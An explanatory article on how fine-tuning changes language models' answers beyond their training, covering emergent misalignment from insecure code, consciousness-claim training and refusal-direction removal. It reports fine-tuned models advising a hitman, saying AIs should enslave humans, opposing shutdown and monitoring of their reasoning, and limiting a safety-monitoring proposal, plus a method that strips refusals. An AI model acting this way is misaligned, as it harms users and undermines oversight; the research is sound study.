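# Side effects of fine-tuning: why a model changes its answers to questions it was never trained on

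## What fine-tuning changes and how a side effect is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to give a general model a particular skill, tone or body of knowledge. It often also changes the model's answers on subjects that the new examples never touch. For example, a model trained to write insecure code can go on to give malicious advice about everyday life. A side effect is a difference between the fine-tuned model's answers to these untrained questions and the answers the same model gave before fine-tuning. Researchers have offered several explanations, from a change in the model's character to damage to the model, and they disagree partly about what the experiments have measured.

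### Next-token prediction and the training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a plain-language guide. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

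p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine these probabilities, to lower a quantity called the loss. For one example the loss is −log p(answer | prompt), which is zero when the model gives the example answer a probability of 1 and grows as the answer becomes less probable. (The textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives both formulas.) The loss contains no term for any other prompt, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment for one example also changes the probabilities of answers to other prompts.

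### Kinds of training

Pre-training applies this loss to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting pre-trained model continues text and does little else. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

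Assistant training, or post-training, turns such a model into something that answers questions. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token loss on prompts paired with written answers, usually counting only the answer's tokens. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model assigns them rewards, and the update makes answers with higher rewards more probable. Researchers who study side effects apply both methods again to finished assistants. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved the model's older abilities better.

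Either method can train all the weights or only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) used rank-32 LoRA on two Qwen models and full-weight training on two GPT models. The smaller update can have effects as broad as those of full training. In one Qwen model studied in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), unsafe advice spread from the trained subject to others in much the same way under both.

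Papers use "base model" to mean different things. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, reserve it for a model that has only been pre-trained. Costa and Vicente use it for any model they had before their own fine-tuning, including GPT-4o, which is already a finished assistant. The base models of Mukherjee and colleagues are all instruction-tuned. Confusing these meanings can seriously mislead a reader, because fine-tuning can undo an assistant's earlier safety training, which a pre-trained model never had. The term "starting model" avoids this problem because it means the model just before the fine-tuning under study, whatever its earlier training.

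### One answer, from 0.1% to 20%

Suppose a model is asked "Would you mind being switched off?" and we measure the probability that it answers "Yes, I would." Before fine-tuning, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2% as the first word and "No" the remaining 99.8%. If the first word is "Yes", the rest of the answer has a probability of 50%, so the full answer has a probability of 0.1%. After fine-tuning on something unrelated, "Yes" has a probability of 25% and "No" has 75%. The rest of the answer now has a probability of 80% after "Yes", so the full answer has a probability of 20%. The loss on this answer has fallen from 6.9 to 1.6 (in natural logarithms), although no training example contained it.

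Someone who always takes the most likely token gets "No" from both models and reports no side effect. Someone who samples one answer from each model will also see no change about four times in five. The rest of the time, they will see "Yes, I would" and may report that the model now objects to being switched off, though it still says "No" three times in four. Measuring the size of the change requires repeated sampling. In 100 answers from each model, "Yes, I would" will most likely never appear before fine-tuning and appear about 20 times after it. Taking only the top answer can also exaggerate a change, since a shift from 49% to 51% looks like a complete reversal.

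Small starting probabilities of this kind are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's top answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when the researchers drew 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that 74% may be scoring error, since a scorer that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests even if no answer were harmful. Scoring error probably doesn't account for most of the 74%, because Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same scorer. So a behaviour that seems to appear only after fine-tuning may have been present before, but too rare to show up in a smaller number of samples.

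A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can skip sampling. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes a fixed bad answer and a fixed good answer to each question, computes the average log-probability per token of each, and tracks how the gap between these averages changes with fine-tuning. This method picks up changes far too small to detect by sampling. The paper also measures freely generated answers separately. This is useful because a rise from 0.0001% to 0.02% is the same 200-fold gain as in the example above, yet almost no user would ever see the bad answer.

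### The standard measurement

Most experiments sample the fine-tuned model's answers to a fixed set of questions it was not trained on, then have a second language model, called the judge model, score them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a typical procedure for measuring emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful or hostile behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. The model answers 72 open-ended questions once each at temperature 1.0, the setting at which sampling follows the model's own probabilities. GPT-4o then scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, in a separate call, for coherence. The study discards refusals, stray computer code and answers that score below 50 for coherence, then counts the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment as misaligned.

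Those cut-offs vary between papers. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a paper on preventing such effects, takes 100 answers to each of eight questions, discards those that score below 30 for coherence, and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 50 for alignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* requires a coherence score of at least 70, so the two papers' misalignment rates are not directly comparable.

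The score means little unless it is compared with the score of the starting model or of a control, which is a second fine-tune of the same size and format without the feature under test. Costa and Vicente made both comparisons on four models, with 30 answers to each of eight questions and GPT-4o as judge. Their control was fine-tuned on a matched set of secure code.

| Mean alignment score (0–100) | Starting model | Secure code (control) | Insecure code | Insecure minus control |
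|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | −51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | −28.0 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | −30.0 |

The control hardly matters for the GPT models, but it matters a lot for Qwen3, whose score fell by 32 points after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 11 points after fine-tuning on harmless code.

The choice of control determines what a comparison can show. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to a set of ordinary questions. That model was much less likely to fulfil unsafe requests than the same model trained on human-written answers to those questions, which suggests that the new content, rather than the mechanics of training, causes the side effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in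 *Position*, instead used content that was odd but harmless. They counted 5.9% of a Llama model's coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.5% after training on answers with a scatological theme. They compared these rates with an earlier report of 4.0% after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code. Without a control, a rate of that size is weak evidence that the harmfulness of the content mattered.

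KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution of answers has moved, with no judge involved. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. In the switched-off example, with all other answers lumped together, it is 0.31 bits when P is the starting model and 1.27 bits when P is the fine-tuned one. Costa and Vicente applied it to a moral questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5, which the models filled in while role-playing 100 characters. The average divergence from starting models to insecure-code models was 2.03 bits, compared with 0.57 bits for the secure-code controls.

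KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its meaning, so swapping the labels "Yes" and "No" throughout leaves it the same. Costa and Vicente had to look at the ratings themselves to see that GPT-4o's use of the two extreme ratings had risen from 19% to 73% (48% in the control). KL is also only a rough guide to damage. Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task determined how much a model forgot, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost performance on other tasks.

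### Activations, directions and steering

Some explanations concern what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Qwen3-235B, for instance, produces 4,096 of them per token after each of its 94 layers. A direction is a pattern in these numbers that goes with some trait or concept. Mukherjee and colleagues found one for unsafe advice by taking the average activations on unsafe answers and subtracting the average on safe answers to the same medical questions. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes, or removing the direction, without changing the weights. This is a stronger test than correlation, because a pattern that goes with a trait can also appear without it. Gupta and colleagues tested two detectors trained on activations to spot deception, and both flagged at least 87%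 of the harmless answers in which a model was openly sarcastic or recited an actor's line. If steering along a direction changes the behaviour, the direction can at least produce it, though fine-tuning may have produced the same behaviour in another way.

### Where the measurements go wrong

According to Gupta and colleagues, many studies of emergent misalignment use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Sampling more answers to each question doesn't solve this problem, because 800 answers to eight questions still cover only eight subjects, and one unusual question can move the average by up to 12.5 points.

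**Judge error.** An imperfect judge overcounts rare behaviour because nearly all the answers it scores lack the behaviour, and it wrongly flags some of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected score as (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), where θ is the true rate, q₁ is the share of answers with the behaviour that the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of answers without it that the judge does not flag. With q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.95, a true rate of 1% gives an expected score of 5.85%. Hand-labelled samples can be used to correct the score.

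The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the scoring rules. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers and found between 3.7% and 12.9% misaligned, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted. In another set, changing only the cut-off rule moved the rate from 27% to 42%. They also note that a common judge prompt begins with a statement that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, which may bias the scores.

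Comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model removes much of this. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) moved its cut-off from 50 to 90, which changed the rates but not the pattern before and after fine-tuning. The comparison fails if the judge errs differently on the two models. In a worked example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge that is three points worse at recognising good answers from the new model turns a true gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. This is a real concern for side effects because fine-tuning often changes a model's style, which could affect the judge's errors.

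An incoherent answer can look like a changed opinion. Costa and Vicente dropped a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because after fine-tuning it answered most questions with code, and only 18 of the 240 answers from the version fine-tuned on insecure code could be scored. Among the models they kept, Qwen3's coherence fell from 98.8 to 45.6 even after fine-tuning on secure code. Discarding incoherent answers helps, but the remaining answers may not be typical. Mukherjee and colleagues discard the whole evaluation when a quarter or more of the answers are degenerate, which seems safer.

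Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce different models even when they differ only in the random seed, which sets, for example, the order of the examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three such runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on accuracy, a wider spread than any change of data or recipe in the study produced. Sampling more answers from one run cannot reveal this variation. Fraser and colleagues trained five models per setting, and in the worst case the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. But fine-tuning on the human-written answers raised that share well above the starting model's in every setting they tried, so the direction of the effect was much more certain than its size.

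## What has been found to change

Any explanation of side effects has to cover at least three findings. Training on insecure code makes some models give hostile and dangerous advice. A model trained to say that it is conscious also starts to object to being shut down or monitored, though its training data mentioned neither. Safety training that discourages models from claiming a mind of their own also seems to make them attribute less of a mind to animals and express less belief in the supernatural. The first two findings come from comparing models before and after fine-tuning. The evidence for the third is less direct, and parts of it look weak.

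### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The paper appeared in Nature in January 2026 and extends a preprint from February 2025. In each example, a user asks for help with code without mentioning security, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, which it doesn't point out. For instance, one user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen.

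The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Four were about the model's wish, its philosophical thoughts about AIs, its views on gender roles and what it would do as ruler of the world. The other four were about a dinner party, a way to make money quickly, a bored user and a user who has had enough of their husband. The fine-tuned GPT-4o suggested that the bored user try expired medicines, proposed hiring a hitman to kill the husband and said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

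GPT-4o also served as the judge, with cut-offs of 50 for coherence and 30 for alignment, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The judge was told emphatically not to miss any harmful case, which could inflate the rate. But the original GPT-4o scored 0% under the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain most of the gap.

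The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the starting model. It was about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer and stronger than GPT-4o, and in single digits in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. GPT-3.5 showed very little misalignment and GPT-4o-mini almost none. Costa and Vicente later also found more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues cite work on smaller open models in which the rate rose with model size in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma.

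**Controls.** Fine-tuning on code doesn't produce this effect by itself. The researchers trained one control model on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests, and another on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, such as for educational purposes. A third, "jailbroken" control learned to comply with harmful requests. None of these models became broadly misaligned in the same way.

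The educational control is the most informative because its code is identical to the code that caused the harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent of the answers matters. An assistant looks malicious if it slips security holes into an unsuspecting user's program, but not if the user asked for them. Inoculation prompts, which ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, use the same difference. The jailbroken control shows that the effect isn't simply a loss of refusals. That model helps with harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code model typically still refuses them but gives harmful answers to harmless questions.

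Fine-tuning on number sequences, rather than code, can also cause misalignment. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue 14,927 number sequences, in which it often used numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The resulting models gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question's format resembled the training data. Models trained on numbers that GPT-4o had generated with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, showed almost no misalignment.

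The effect also does not depend on earlier safety training. The researchers fine-tuned the pre-trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same code. It then answered every question with code, so they wrote the questions into a small web application for the model to complete. The version trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the version trained on secure code. The exact rates are harder to interpret here because a line of malicious code can count as both the trained behaviour and a side effect.

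To see when the misalignment appears, the researchers tested the Qwen assistant every ten training steps, using five random seeds. At first, the probability of misaligned answers changed quickly whether the training code was secure or insecure. After about 40 steps, it kept rising in the models trained on insecure code and levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code. By then, the two groups already differed in how secure the code they wrote was, and both kept learning their tasks afterwards. Stopping training early is therefore not a simple way to keep the trained skill without the side effect.

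Nature published the referee reports and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*. One referee recommended acceptance and found it very surprising that fine-tuning on insecure code led to misanthropy. Another still had substantial reservations after two rounds of review.

The sceptical referee first objected that the effect was small. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, which were separate from the paper's eight main questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact number matters little, since a model that tells users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it does so only a few percent of the time. That is a fair defence of the claim that the effect exists, but it helps less in comparing explanations, because some of them predict a large effect and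 others a small one.

The referee also questioned the judge model and the use of a single temperature. The authors tested the judge on a model they had instructed to be either evil or helpful, and the judge could tell the two apart. They also read the answers themselves and broadly agreed with the judge's scores, though they found some failures. They repeated the GPT-4o test at lower temperatures and found misalignment at all of them, with no clear pattern. Another suggestion was that words such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload" in the code might cause the effect. The dataset doesn't contain "exploit" or "kill", and "payload" occurs only five times in 6,000 examples. The educational control contains the same code anyway.

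In the second round of review, the referee mainly objected that the result was unsurprising. Earlier research had shown that refusals depend on a single direction in a model's activations, so a narrow dataset could plausibly remove refusals everywhere. The reply was that refusal concerns harmful requests, while the fine-tuned models give harmful answers to harmless ones. The jailbroken control supports this distinction, since it lost its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned.

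They answered the referee's doubt about the educational control less convincingly. The referee pointed out that a request for insecure code "for a class" is a strong, benign cue, and that the model may simply respond to the cue without representing anyone's intent. In reply, they cited later studies in which subtly bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice, and in which features inside the model resembled a "toxic persona". Those studies bear on what the misaligned models have learned, but they don't show what the educational prompts did. The control shows that context changes the side effect, but not how.

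The referee also thought "emergent" misused a term from the study of complex systems. The name stayed because machine-learning researchers use the word for abilities that appear in larger models and not in smaller ones. The referee also doubted that anyone would fine-tune a real product entirely on bad examples. The reply cites an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, in which 75% of the examples had to be bad to cause misalignment with insecure code, but only 25% with medical advice. It also cites *Thought Crime* (2025), which found misalignment rates for GPT-4.1 of 48% after training on medical data, 40% after legal data and 51% after security data. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 18%, 5% and 14%. The effect therefore extends well beyond code, though its size varies about tenfold across these models and subjects.

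### Claims of consciousness

GPT-4.1 normally denies that it is conscious or has feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short questions and answers in which it says that it is conscious and has emotions, while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested whether this training changed any of 20 preferences that the examples never mention, using both single questions and conversations in which an automated auditor questions the model over several turns. They take no position on whether any model is conscious.

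The fine-tuned model's answers changed most on self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its reasoning. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which the original model never did. It also expressed opposition to having its weights deleted or its persona changed, a desire for more independence, and dislike of having its written reasoning monitored. Its answers included requests for memory that lasts between conversations and claims that AI models deserve moral consideration. They also showed more empathy towards humans.

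Chua and colleagues saw no clear change in the model's attitude to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, or in any wish for a physical body. A general increase in complaints or desires is therefore an unlikely explanation for the other changes, because it should have affected these answers too.

The researchers trained one control model to say it was running on a toaster. This is also a strange claim about itself, but the model's preferences did not differ significantly from the original's. Another control learned to deny being conscious, in short answers of the same format. These results suggest that the content of the claim matters, and that neither the format nor the oddness of the answers is enough to cause the effect. A third model learned to say it was a conscious human, and behaved somewhat differently from the one trained to say it was a conscious AI. If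 the effect came only from imitating people, who value their survival and privacy, these two models should probably have been more alike.

Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less. One reader noted that in the longer conversations, DeepSeek showed almost no change on most questions about safety research, apart from a dislike of being lied to in tests. One of the researchers replied that their earlier experiments of this kind had also given weaker results in Qwen and DeepSeek models. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes related training on texts about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation. It used several measures of how cooperative the models remained, such as their accuracy when a user pushes a wrong opinion, and found that these measures could change independently of each other, depending on the starting model.

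Models can give similar answers without fine-tuning. When Chua and colleagues instructed the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, most preferences shifted in the same directions as in the fine-tuned model, and much more strongly. This weakens the case for reading the fine-tuned model's answers as new and settled preferences, since a single instruction can produce a stronger version of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 gave a similar pattern of answers with neither fine-tuning nor instructions, although they express uncertainty about being conscious rather than claiming to be.

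**Tests of action.** Most of the tests measure the model's stated preferences. In one test of its actions, a simulated user asks for help with a proposal to analyse AI models' reasoning for safety purposes. When the user invited its ideas, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 sometimes added clauses that limited this monitoring. The researchers don't count this as misaligned, because the user had asked for the model's ideas and the model added the clauses openly.

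The models acted on their new preferences only when the researchers prompted them to. They still helped with tasks that they said conflicted with those preferences, and the researchers never saw them subvert a task. On the questions used to test for emergent misalignment, the model sometimes asked for unlimited autonomy, but only in one of ten prompt settings, and it said it wanted this so that it could keep helping users. The evidence so far is much stronger for a change in stated views than for a change in conduct, and the researchers call for a fuller set of behavioural tests.

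**Criticism of the training answers.** A commenter on the online announcement of *Consciousness Cluster* argued that the training answers did not sound like anything an AI would say. Data that a model would be unlikely to produce itself are called off-policy. Perhaps fine-tuning has such wide effects only when it forces a model to give unnatural answers. The commenter proposed testing this by instructing the original model to role-play as a conscious AI, recording its answers to the training questions, and then fine-tuning it on those answers without the instruction.

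One of the researchers first pointed to the toaster control, whose answers were just as unnatural and had no significant effect. The researcher then ran the proposed test with natural answers, using the same number of examples and the same training settings, and the preferences shifted even more than before. So unnatural answers are not necessary for the effect. The new answers were also longer and said more about consciousness and emotions, which the researcher guesses is why the shift was larger, so the run doesn't show that naturalness strengthened the effect. Longer answers also have more room for remarks about shutdown or privacy, which would put the tested preferences into the training data.

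**Criticism of the error bars.** The same commenter objected that the error bars left out a source of variation. Fine-tuning runs differ by random seed, but the automated conversations are random too, so even a single model gets different scores when the auditor questions it again. The original GPT-4.1 should therefore have had error bars too. The commenter also asked how six observations could support a 95% confidence interval, and suggested 30 repetitions for every model and preference. Six observations are enough under standard assumptions, but the interval has to extend about 2.6 standard errors either way instead of the usual 2, and it covers only the kinds of variation present in those observations. The criticism matters most for the small shifts in the open models and less for the overall pattern in GPT-4.1, which also appears in the single questions.

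### Safety training, animal minds and spiritual belief

If claiming to be conscious changes a model's other views, training a model to deny it might change them too. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, looked for this in three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, all finished assistants. The team, most of whom work at Google, did not compare models before and after safety training. They took the finished models and removed the direction in their activations that goes with refusing harmful requests. If r is this direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the model's activations at some point, the intervention is

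x′ = x − (r · x) r,

which leaves x with no component along r. Attacks that had succeeded at most 8% of the time then mostly succeeded. Kim and colleagues treat the altered model as a stand-in for the model without safety training.

In a separate intervention, the researchers steered the models towards claiming consciousness, along the direction that separates answers affirming the model's own consciousness from answers denying it. Most of the test questions came from a psychological questionnaire that asks for ratings from 0 to 10, for example of the extent to which a cheetah experiences emotions or a car has free will. A panel of 500 US residents had answered most of the same questions in 2023.

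| Mean rating of mind (0–10) | Original models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, wind, trees and the like | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

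Belief in the supernatural rose as well. On 13 items such as ghosts, karma and astrology, scored from 0 (definitely does not exist) to 3 (definitely does), the average rose from 1.20 to 1.63 with the refusal direction removed and to 2.11 with steering. Belief in God, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose from 4.58 to 4.81 and 5.01, respectively. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) had reported much the same effect of removing the refusal direction a few months earlier. Because it used the same method, its result doesn't show whether removing a direction is a good substitute for a model without safety training.

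One comparison looks at Llama-3-8B before and after its assistant training. The angle between the refusal direction and the direction for attributing minds to non-human things was 100 degrees in the pre-trained model and 110 degrees in the finished assistant. The angle between refusal and consciousness went from 94 to 100 degrees. As a check, the researchers asked about physical properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability, and found no significant shift. These results suggest that assistant training pushes the idea of non-human minds away from the idea of refusing, though only slightly and in the one model they could test. The comparison covers all of Llama's assistant training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, which is only a part of it.

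Adding the consciousness direction could make a model more inclined to affirm anything, with no change in its view of minds, because the direction comes from subtracting answers that deny something from answers that affirm it. The detailed results give this objection a good deal of support. After steering, the average ratings for chatbots, cars, mountains, animals and people all lie between 6.8 and 7.6. The original models rated humans about five points above technology, and steering reduces that gap to 0.3. The pattern is even clearer for the 13 supernatural items, whose ratings ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism before steering and from 2.05 to 2.16 after it. If steering had given the model a richer view of minds and spirits, it would presumably still rate hypnotism as more credible than vampires.

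A simple tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the results either, because it should have raised the ratings for humans, which barely moved. Perhaps steering pulls every answer towards the same moderately positive value. The control with physical properties doesn't show whether this is so, because it measured the angles between directions, not the steered answers. A direct test would be to ask the steered models how durable a robot is.

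Kim and colleagues argue that the interventions make models more human-like. They asked the models 95 questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Removing the refusal direction lowered the KL divergence from the human answers by 0.31, and steering lowered it by 0.83. For example, the original models leaned towards saying there is no life after death, while the steered models leaned towards saying there is, as most Americans do. But KL divergence rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to an answer many people choose, so any intervention that makes a model less certain can lower it. Steering also made the models' ratings of minds less like people's. Averaged over the four categories that people rated, the distance from the human average rose from 0.6 points to 3.8. Geoff Keeling, one of the researchers,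 said in Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* that human-like answers are hardly surprising when you push a model so hard to think like a human.

The results from removing the refusal direction are more credible, since the altered models still rate animals well above technology and still consider hypnotism more likely than vampires. The results vary widely between models. Gemma-2-2B's rating of its own consciousness rose from 1.88 to 7.56, while Gemma-2-9B's rose only from 0.00 to 0.15. Yet Gemma-2-9B's rating of animal minds still rose from 2.92 to 4.12. In that model, at least, the higher animal rating can't have come from a new belief that it is conscious. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that self-attributed consciousness caused the other changes.

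Removing the refusal direction did not harm a model's ability to reason about what people think and want. Steering cut accuracy on one of the two tests of this ability by 6.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 40.5%, according to the paper's supplementary results, although the paper reports that neither intervention harms the ability. Nell Watson, an AI researcher, told Live Science that developers may tune the most advanced models quite differently from small open ones like these.

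### Similarities and differences

In each case, training a model to change one kind of answer also changed its answers on other subjects, in ways related in meaning to the training. Models trained to write insecure code gave harmful advice, and models trained to claim consciousness objected to being shut down. Random damage to a model would be unlikely to produce this pattern, although it could add to it. Where researchers trained control models on harmless content in the same format, the effect was far smaller.

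The side effects depend on the starting model as well as the data, so the content of the training examples cannot fully explain them. Training on the same insecure code leaves GPT-4o-mini almost unchanged but makes GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers about half the time. GPT-4.1 was also the most responsive of the three models trained to claim consciousness.

The sizes of the changes can't be put on one scale, because the studies variously count misaligned answers, score stated preferences and average ratings, but the consistency of the changes can be compared. Training on insecure code produces the most harmful answers and the least consistent behaviour. Even GPT-4.1 answers acceptably about half the time, and its misaligned answers don't seem to serve any single goal. The models that claim to be conscious express a more coherent set of views, roughly that an AI's thinking has value and deserves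 protection, and they remain cooperative. In the Google study, the direction of change was nearly the same in all three models, but the size varied. The tidiest results came from steering, but the yes-saying objection is also strongest for those results.

Prompts also have different effects in the first two cases. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifts its preferences more than fine-tuning does. But showing a model examples of insecure code in the prompt did not make it broadly misaligned, according to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File*. The two results are compatible, because an instruction to play a part is a much more direct request than a set of flawed programs. A prompt can therefore substitute for fine-tuning in some cases but not in others.

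## The view that the model takes on a different character

The best-known explanation of side effects is that fine-tuning changes which character the model speaks as. On this view, a model trained to slip security holes into users' programs ends up answering as the kind of person who would do that, and such a person would also give dangerous advice to bored users. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic stated the idea most fully in February 2026 and called it the persona selection model. They do not claim to have originated it, and they list earlier versions, starting in 2022 with Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, followed by Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, Byrnes, and nostalgebraist.

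### One character among many

During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of texts such as stories and forum arguments, which is easier if it represents what the people in them want and believe. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants too. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of both people's aims. Pre-training text contains enormous numbers of people, fictional characters and machines, so the model learns to write in the voices of many different personas.

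A chat with an AI assistant is written like a script with two speakers, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Assistant training then determines what the assistant is like. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. They are willing to call the character honest, resentful or malicious, but are wary of describing the model itself that way.

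This view leads to a rule for predicting side effects: training an assistant to answer prompt x with y should make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including on other prompts. The rule applies even to choices that look innocent. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential might train it to say that it doesn't know them. That is a small lie, so the rule predicts that the assistant will become more willing to lie about other things. Training it to say that it can't share them should avoid this. The rule also suggests that training an assistant to deny having any moral status could backfire, by producing a character who believes it deserves better and hides that belief.

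Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI and worked on the insecure-code experiments, holds a similar view. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 podcast interview, he describes fine-tuning as a search for a personality that matches the training data. An assistant who sabotages Python code but is kind and honest about everything else would be a very odd person, and pre-training text contains few people like that, so a generally bad assistant is more likely to begin with. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation of why the change spreads, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

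### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues also describe a stricter version of the view, in which fine-tuning works roughly like conditioning a probability distribution. The pre-trained model implicitly spreads its bets over hypotheses about who is writing, and each training example raises the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the others. For two competing characters, this is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

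posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the example if the first character wrote it, divided by its probability if the second one did.

Suppose the model can be only one of two characters, a malicious assistant or a helpful one, with prior odds of 1 to 999. When asked for ordinary code, the malicious assistant leaves a security hole half the time, and the helpful one does so by mistake 5% of the time. One insecure program therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 in favor of the malicious one. If the request includes an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for insecure code, both characters comply 90% of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the program is no evidence for either character. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the later rows treat the examples as independent.

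| | No request for insecure code | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code if malicious | 50% | 90% |
| Insecure code if helpful | 5% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1 |
| Probability of malicious character after 1 example | 1% | 0.1% |
| After 3 examples | 50% | 0.1% |
| After 6 examples | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The formula may also explain why the starting model matters so much. Evans guesses that weaker models show little misalignment after training on insecure code because they don't grasp what is bad about it. They would have to notice the security hole and recognise that the user never asked for it and may be fooled by it. If a model can't tell a flawed program from a sound one, the program is about equally likely under both characters, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Other narrow datasets do misalign weaker models, which fits this guess if the faults in those datasets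 are easier to recognise. Evans thinks the guess explains only part of the variation between models.

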